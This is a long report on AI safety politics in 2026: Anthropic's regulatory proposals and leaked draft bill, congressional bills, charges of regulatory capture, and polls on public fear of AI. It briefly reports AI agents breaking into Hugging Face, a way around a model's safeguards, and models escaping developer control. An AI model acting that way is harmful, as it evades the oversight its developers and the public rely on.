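Mythos also changed what Anthropic asked for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why the company had previously sought little more than transparency. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape human control, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written too early could have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He said Anthropic had seen this in its own voluntary policy, where rules that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort.

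Amodei now wanted binding rules, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's power over aircraft. Models above a certain training size would have to pass an outside test in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favoritism. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. He added that AI might soon be more like nuclear material than an airplane, in which case these measures wouldn't be enough.

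Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised "substantial financial backing". Spending money on the request shows more commitment than making a speech, though the essay doesn't name a sum.

The essay also contains an argument that opponents of regulation can use. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concludes that democracies should deny advanced chips to their adversaries while regulating at home. A legislator who accepts the comparison could just as easily conclude that the United States shouldn't risk losing any time.

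The administration had reached that conclusion before he wrote. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the administration titled its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. After the September 2026 calls to slow down, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology, Basu reported.

### Congress in the summer and autumn of 2026

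Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the most important draft in June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called the plan, then known as the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

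The draft became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days before the bill was introduced. The break-in can't have inspired the bill, which had been in draft since early June, but it may have drawn some attention to it.

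*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. The bill was a direct response to the hack and came within two days of its disclosure, while years of forecasts had not produced such a proposal.

Coxon's resignation on September 8 brought statements from members of both parties within days. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain early signs of it, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. The resignation probably gave the bill a larger audience rather than causing it, since a bill of that size takes more than a few days to write and Sanders had wanted to halt new data centers before Coxon resigned.

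Attention did not quickly lead to votes. On September 14, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills in the House and Senate in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Three days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The House did pass a bill that week about who pays for the electricity that data centers use.

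The White House chose the voluntary accord of September 29 instead, though Mascellino notes that its text allows for the measures to become law eventually. The accord specifies what companies should check in more detail than the 2023 commitments did, but it also relies on the companies to carry it out.

### How much became law

| Stage | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House pledges by groups of companies | 2 | Seven companies in July 2023, six in September 2026 |
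| Presidential orders on testing frontier models | 2 | Biden's in October 2023, since revoked, and Trump's in June 2026 |
| Federal AI bills introduced | Dozens by September 14, 2026 | Safety, but also industry growth and other subjects |
| Federal AI bills past a House committee | 11 in summer 2026 | One would require outside audits and incident reports from developers of advanced AI |
| Federal laws limiting the training or release of frontier models | 0 | |
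| State laws on frontier safety | 3 | SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois |

The table leaves out hearings, letters and speeches, which are too numerous and too loosely defined to count. It also leaves out the many state laws on subjects such as chatbots and children.

Anthropic says it helped to pass all three state laws, which makes them the best evidence that a lab's warnings can lead to binding rules. But the rules are modest and mainly require disclosure, and California's wouldn't let the state block a dangerous model. The failure of SB 1047 also contributed to the three laws, because legislators learned from it how much the industry would resist. Consistent with the record, a supporter of the labs could say that Anthropic helped to pass something where a stronger bill had failed, while a critic could say that the industry defeated a strong bill and one company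 then took credit for a weak one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made the charge most bluntly in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups. A month later Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to a senator alarmed by the news that people were using dubious studies to get open models "regulated out of existence". (An open model is one that anybody can download and run.)

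Together, they argue that large labs resemble Yandle's bootleggers, because they can afford rules that would put a start-up out of business. In their account, frightened legislators who don't understand the technology turn to the labs for help, and the labs describe their own practices as the standard. The resulting rules hurt developers of open models most, because they can't take back a released model or watch how people use it. The big labs end up with fewer competitors and official recognition as responsible companies.

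The laws passed so far don't fit Sacks's argument about start-ups very well. SB 53 and RAISE put duties only on model developers, and most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The start-up from the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue, would have almost no duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it also covers only the handful of companies building the most advanced models. These rules cost Anthropic money and spare the small companies Sacks wanted to protect. He could answer that thresholds can fall once a regulator exists, and that fifty different state laws are a burden even for a mid-sized company.

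Most of the lobbying also counts against the charge. If the big labs had wanted regulation to protect them from competitors, SB 1047 would have suited them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it. In 2026 technology companies tried to cut the time the government gets with each new model from 90 days to 14. These companies were trying to avoid regulation, which is self-interested but close to the opposite of what Sacks described.

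LeCun's point about open models is harder to dismiss, because any rule that makes developers responsible for later misuse burdens those who give their models away more than others, wherever the size threshold is set. He also had an interest in the matter, since his employer, Meta, was the most prominent American company releasing open models.

Regulatory capture better describes two other things. The first is Amodei's push for tighter limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The limits would hold back Chinese labs that compete with Anthropic, while Nvidia and the equipment makers would lose sales. His national security argument may be right, but the policy also suits his company. The second is that a company can capture regulation by weakening it. Sacks and LeCun worried that rules would be too strict for everyone else, but the bill that leaked in October made safety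 advocates worry that they would be too gentle on Anthropic.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft is the most useful document for judging the company's motives, because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. Several of its terms differ from what Amodei had requested four months earlier.

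| | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against abuse | A federal court, if Commerce asks and makes the case |
| Dangers that justify blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, a model escaping its developer's control |
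| How bad the danger must be | "Unacceptable risks" | Foreseeable and imminent, with over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured |

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let a lab pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would give evaluators who found an imminent risk 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*; Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

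The bill's word "imminent" may matter more than its dollar threshold. Amodei estimated that the swarm of AI agents he warned about in September could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times the threshold. But a judge could reasonably find that something at least six months away isn't imminent. The break-in at Hugging Face had hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, by Amodei's account. Commerce would have had to persuade a court that the next such incident would be far worse and was about to happen.

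#### Overriding the states

The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws that Anthropic helped pass. The draft would not have overridden state laws on child safety or civil rights.

The FRONTIER Act would override much the same laws, so this wasn't unusual by itself. But Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic's version would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

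#### The objections

Critics objected to nearly every stage of the process. Bullock expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Calvin noted that the judge would have to weigh how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving it on sale. The judge would also not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, who would know far more about AI than the court.

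Hashim also thought the bill was too rigid. It would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress. That would be a strange choice for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive within about a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law replacing state ones should at least be able to change with the technology.

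Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But the timing bothered him, because the FRONTIER Act dated from the start of the summer, before the break-ins and resignations had made stronger rules politically possible, and Anthropic was circulating a weaker draft afterward.

#### The company's reply

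A spokesperson first said that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Within days Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, gave a longer answer. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced and disputed it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

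Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He conceded the wording on state laws wasn't precise enough and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the principle of overriding some state law, partly because some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without it. He said Anthropic had copied the thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

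He argued that the power to block a model is large and that the government could abuse it. He wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as it can with urgent workplace dangers, but under a meaningful standard. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison fails because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He also objected to letting the lab choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

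Cimino had a point about abuse, since the government had already forced one of Anthropic's models off the market without giving a specific reason. Mowshowitz was right that this shows the need for a formal procedure with a quick route to court, but the draft put nearly all the burden on the government. A company that mainly feared catastrophe would probably have divided the burden more evenly.

The backlash seems to have had an effect. In November Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with such a law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. These positions are much closer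 to the critics' than to the October draft's. But the October draft was legislative text and these are principles, so the fair comparison will be with the next bill Anthropic shows to Congress.

### Did the government punish Anthropic for warning?

Anthropic has had two serious conflicts with the Trump administration. The evidence that the administration was punishing the company for its warnings is weak in the first case and mixed in the second.

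The Pentagon dispute began over a contract, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". That label bars military contractors from using the company's products in their Pentagon work, and the government normally keeps it for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

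Anthropic sued in March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that officials had illegally retaliated against it for airing the contract dispute in public. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and the company was still in court with the Pentagon when it published its prospectus in October.

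Judge Lin's finding concerns retaliation for speech about military contracts, not about extinction or Mythos. OpenAI's leaders had signed the same statement on extinction, and the Pentagon didn't label OpenAI a risk. Anthropic's lobbying on state laws had already annoyed the White House in 2025, and Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering, so officials may have been less patient with it than they would have been with another supplier. If so, the warnings were at most a contributing cause of the label.

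The second conflict was the export-control order of June 12, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. This one is more plausibly connected to the warnings. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that models of this class could endanger banks and power grids, and then officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They may have believed the company. If so, the order wasn't retaliation, and a lab that persuades a government its product is dangerous should expect the government to act on that, sometimes clumsily. Mowshowitz thinks this first use of the power permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability.

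The experience may also explain some of the October draft. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft would have barred any agency other than Commerce from suspending a model. But Cimino said it wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls, so officials might have been able to issue the June order even if Anthropic's bill had been law.

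## What do the warnings do to public fear and public trust?

The politicians who decide how to treat AI companies answer to voters, and by the autumn of 2026 most American voters were worried about AI. Warnings could have made people more afraid of AI, changed how much they trust the companies that build it, or made them want stricter rules. These effects can occur separately. Someone can be terrified of AI but expect Congress to make things worse, or have no fear of AI but still want safety tests, just as they would want elevators inspected.

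### Polls after the September warnings

The British firm Public First began polling for Politico on September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on September 18, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

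| Poll | When | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried that they will |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27, 1,202 adults | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35%, not so concerned 14%, not concerned at all 11% |
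| AP-NORC | Published October 8 | The speed of AI's development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Poll answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easy to agree with. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The questions are too different for these figures, taken four months apart, to show a rise in fear.

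Comparisons with 2023 invite the same mistake. In November of that year, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how worried they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% chose one of the top two answers. The 30-point gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73% isn't reliable evidence of a rise in worry, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race and Quinnipiac about a threat to it.

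### Did fear rise?

The only safe comparison is between two polls in which the same pollster asked the same question. Even then, each poll has a margin of error, because the pollster interviews a sample and not everyone. For a change between two polls, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Quinnipiac's margin was 3.5 points in September and 3.3 in March, so

margin for the change = √(3.5² + 3.3²) = 4.8 points.

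Quinnipiac's earlier release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September the figure was 53%. The margin of error on that change is 4.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The share did not measurably rise, even though the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the summer's break-ins, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls.

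The big increase had come in the eleven months before Mythos. The share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025, which is far more than chance would produce with samples of similar size.

This question is a weak test of the effect of the most serious warnings, because somebody who fears extinction in ten years may still find AI useful for planning meals. The survival question would be a better test, but neither Quinnipiac's September release nor press reports of the Politico poll include an earlier figure for comparison.

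AP-NORC's 64% also looks much less striking beside older polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, before any of that year's main warnings except Amodei's first essay. YouGov (2026) reported 71% in a poll on May 9–11. The pollsters offered different answer choices. In Pew's poll 16% were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of respondents. Without the unsure, Pew's figure becomes 63 ÷ 84, or 75%. The 11-point gap between Pew and AP-NORC doesn't prove that worry fell, since people who are pushed for an answer may settle on "about right". But the polls don't support the idea that the September warnings convinced Americans that AI was moving too fast, because most already thought so.

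#### Liberals and conservatives

Over a longer period, fear of extinction has risen among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov (2025) had already found that concern about the end of the human race had grown since March of that year, so part of the overall increase came before the 2026 warnings.

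Both groups could hear the same executives, so the warnings alone can't explain why only liberals changed. One possible reason is that AI became associated with President Trump, who has promoted it and dismissed its dangers. Liberals may also follow news outlets that covered the warnings more. Either way, the effect of a warning seems to depend on the listener's politics. Still, the gap was only 10 points in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

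### The same people, asked twice

The best evidence on the warnings of spring 2026 is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It reports two surveys of roughly 1,300 people each, the first from February 17 to March 20 and the second from June 16 to July 19. Because 1,241 people took part in both, a change in the results can't come from having reached a different kind of person the second time.

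The two surveys happen to be well timed, with the first taken before the Mythos announcement in April and the second after the posts about self-improving AI in June. The second ended two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the worst incidents of the summer couldn't have affected the answers.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Bigger than the margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
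| Annenberg: AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | No |
| Annenberg: the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | No |
| Annenberg: opposed to new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | Yes |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 53% | No |
| Quinnipiac: opposed to a data center in their community | 65% | 72% | Yes |

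Opposition to data centers rose by about 12 points in four months, while answers to the other two Annenberg questions hardly changed. The share of people who said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was also nearly flat, at 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second. Mythos caused a great stir in Washington and at banks, but it apparently had much less effect on the average American's view of AI.

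This is decent evidence against a large effect, but there could still be a small one. Annenberg's estimate for the change in negative views ranges from a seven-point fall to a two-point rise. The question also covers AI's impact in general, so someone who became more worried about hackers and more hopeful about medicine could have given the same answer both times.

### Fear that ranks last

Few voters treat AI as a priority, even among those who think it could kill them. In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and about 2% did both. Most of those who named AI therefore weren't expecting extinction, and presumably had jobs or electricity bills in mind.

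The September warnings don't seem to have changed this much. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned that month by a new organization. Its founder, Alex Bores, had lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The organization campaigns on AI and would have been happy to publish a higher ranking, so this one is easy to believe.

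People may say "likely" to a pollster without believing it the way they believe rent is due on Friday. Or they may believe it but think no politician can do anything about it. A truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the AP mentioned the *Terminator* films and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was self-driving trucks.

### Do people believe the executives?

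Asked about motives in the Politico poll, about half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" and described the skeptics as a loud minority.

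That conclusion goes a little too far, because people can think a speaker is sincere but wrong. The poll also shows that some of the fear has other sources. Because 63% see at least a moderate risk and only about half think the leaders are sincere, at least about 13% of Americans see the risk without being convinced that the leaders believe their own warnings.

Being believed has not made the leaders trusted. Quinnipiac asked in late September how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies:

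- a lot: 3%
- some: 21%
- not so much: 29%
- none at all: 45%

The two polls were less than two weeks apart, so it is reasonable to treat them as describing the same public. Even if all of the 24% of Americans with some trust in the leaders are among the 50% who think they are sincere, at least about a quarter of Americans must think that the leaders mean what they say about extinction and still have little trust in them. These views are consistent, because people who believe an executive when he says his product might kill them have a reason to distrust him if he keeps building it.

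The low trust also can't be simply a result of the 2026 warnings, because the public was souring on the industry before most of them. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked respondents whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests. The share who said yes was only 5% in both April 2025 and March 2026. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, so people who formed an opinion of the industry nearly always formed a bad one.

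The questions about motives and trust both treat AI leaders as one group, so the answers can't show whether people view Anthropic, which has warned the most, more or less favorably than Google or Meta, which have said much less. That comparison would be the most useful for judging whether warnings help the companies that make them, because the same news about data centers and jobs affects every AI company. If people trusted Anthropic more than Google, its warnings might be one reason, but so might its products or its quarrel with the Pentagon.

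Public opinion does matter to the companies. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list public hostility to AI and data centers as a key risk in its prospectus. Gizmodo noted that protests had reportedly included several incidents involving gunfire and at least one Molotov cocktail. SpaceX, which had gone public earlier in the year, hadn't given public opposition to AI the same attention.

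### Support for rules

Support for regulation is higher than either fear or trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% wanted the standards without sharing that concern. A Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

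Most of this support also came before the September warnings. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. That rise is about as large as the margin of error, so it may not be real. In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction, YouGov read its exact wording to 1,001 voters, and 70% agreed with it. Support this high leaves little room for a warning to raise it.

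The 86% support for safety standards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because respondents could agree to the standards without giving anything up. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69% in the same poll agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China in AI, so at least 55% must have agreed with both. The poll doesn't show which goal they would give up if they had to choose, and Congress faces that choice.

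Americans are more divided over how far to go. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI, because it is already "good enough", and continuing to build better systems, they preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some people who choose a pause when given two options probably want something milder. Public opinion is therefore closer to Amodei's proposal than to Sanders's ban, though the public held much the same view of AI's speed before Amodei made the proposal.

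#### How fear, trust and rules are related

Justin Bullock (not the LawAI researcher quoted earlier), Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, studied how perceived risk, trust and support for restricting AI are connected. They surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, so the statement on extinction came out during or close to the interviews. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, or to harm them, other Americans or future generations. The researchers averaged these answers to measure perceived risk. Respondents also said how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI systems, and whether they supported slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms.

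The researchers then estimated how each attitude was related to support for the policies, holding constant the other attitudes and characteristics such as age, income and politics. The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread.

| One standard deviation more of | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
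| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear effect |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Fear was by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI down. On the seven-point scale, 0.49 standard deviations is about three quarters of a point, so a very frightened person and a fairly relaxed one would give noticeably different answers. People who trusted the companies were less keen on slowing AI down, presumably because they expected them to behave well without being forced.

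A lab's warning could therefore raise support for regulation by frightening people and slightly lower it by making the lab seem honest. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning raised both fear and trust by a tenth of a standard deviation. Support for slowing AI would rise by 0.049 because of the fear and fall by 0.014 because of the trust, for a net increase of 0.035. A lab that hoped to avoid regulation by being frank would have to raise trust more than three times as much as it raised fear.

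This assumes that the attitudes cause each other in that order, which a single survey can't show. Someone who already dislikes AI may call it dangerous, distrust its makers and support a ban because of that dislike. Or someone may first decide that AI should be banned because it threatens her job, and then agree with every negative statement about it in the survey.

### Data centers, jobs and break-ins

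In 2026, poll answers changed most on questions about data centers, and the labs' warnings had little to do with that. In March, Quinnipiac asked people who opposed a data center in their area for their reasons, and 72% gave electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The journalist Josh Marshall argued in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) that opposition to data centers and fear of extinction are two separate kinds of hostility toward the same thing. Annenberg's results fit this, since opposition to data centers rose sharply while general pessimism about AI did not. The two can still mix in a poll, because a family angry about its electricity bill may give a harsher answer to any question that mentions AI.

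Worry about jobs is a more complicated rival explanation, because the labs have warned about job losses too. According to Quinnipiac, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May found that most expected AI to take away American jobs, as they had for the past year. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published in August, reported a Pew survey from late June in which young adults' concern was still rising and many were worried about losing work.

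Some of that worry could come from Amodei's forecasts about entry-level jobs. In March, Fortune (2026) blamed the widespread angst partly on such predictions, including an Anthropic report that AI could in theory do most of the tasks in business, finance, law and coding. This is plausible, but it rests on the worry having followed the predictions. Young people looking for work can also see how many employers are hiring, and they would worry about that even if Amodei had said nothing.

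The effect of the break-ins is the hardest to separate from that of the warnings. Quinnipiac's release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which could mean Coxon's posts, Amodei's essay or news of what the agents had done at Hugging Face. When asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The September warnings were largely about the second danger. If they had been the main influence on public opinion, one would expect that danger to come out ahead, or at least close.

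### A survey before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, came closer to showing cause and effect by asking people the same questions immediately before and after they heard a warning. They surveyed the audience at a book event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for years, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

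Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from about 51% to 57%. Of those who answered twice, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

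| How much they already knew about the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' views changed the most, while none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. If the same is true of the wider public, warnings should most affect people who haven't heard the argument before, and each further warning should have less effect. That would help explain why the polls changed so little in 2026, when many Americans had already heard some version of the argument.

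The audience was not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their answers started at about 50%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Some may have given a higher answer the second time because they sensed what the speaker wanted. Nobody took the survey after an unrelated talk, so we can't tell how much answers would have changed anyway. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analyzed the results. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can make interested newcomers more worried on the same evening, but it doesn't show whether the added worry lasted.

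### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Soares runs a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop, so he gains no customers by describing AI as powerful. Amodei does gain customers this way, and 26% of Americans think such warnings are marketing. The Harvard event therefore can't show how people react when the warning comes from a company that sells the product. Bullock et al. mention an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) that varied the message and found that descriptions of AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Like the Harvard survey, it concerns the message, not the speaker. Research on "stealing thunder" does compare speakers, but mostly for faults that have already come to light.

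To measure how much the speaker matters, researchers could give the same warning to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that it came from the head of a lab and the other that it came from a university scientist with no ties to the industry. A third group would read something unrelated. Everyone would then answer separate questions about fear of AI, trust in the labs and support for rules, and again two weeks later, in case the first reaction wore off or reversed, as it did with the ads for cigarettes and sweeteners.

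To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of its three groups, or roughly four times as many in total as Quinnipiac interviewed in September. The lab's version might frighten people more than the scientist's if they take it as an insider's confession, or less if they take it as an advertisement. If it raised trust in the lab and left fear unchanged, that would support the claim that the warnings are marketing.

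## Are the warnings self-serving hype or honest disclosure?

About half of Americans think that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean what they say, and about a quarter think the warnings are marketing. Both groups could be right. A man who sells smoke alarms profits from people's fear of fires, but he may be afraid of fires himself, and fires are a real danger. People who argue about AI warnings often decide whether the speaker profits and assume this also settles whether he is sincere and whether the warning is true.

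### The case that the warnings are hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complained about "criti-hype", his term for criticism that helps the companies it attacks. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* passes on an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg in effect sells investors a "mind-control ray" when he claims that Meta is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling minds repeats that sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to talk of AI that fires nuclear weapons. Vinsel was criticizing the critics, though, whereas AI companies make the frightening claims themselves.

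*The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, treats talk of doom as part of the industry's promotion. In the KQED podcast interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender called doomerism "another kind of AI hype", because a company that says its system could kill everyone is also saying that the system is powerful. She thinks optimists and doomers agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will turn out well. She also objects to what she calls "citations to the future", where AI companies ask people to judge their products by what later ones will do. Nobody would accept a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon on the grounds that a later model will get 50.

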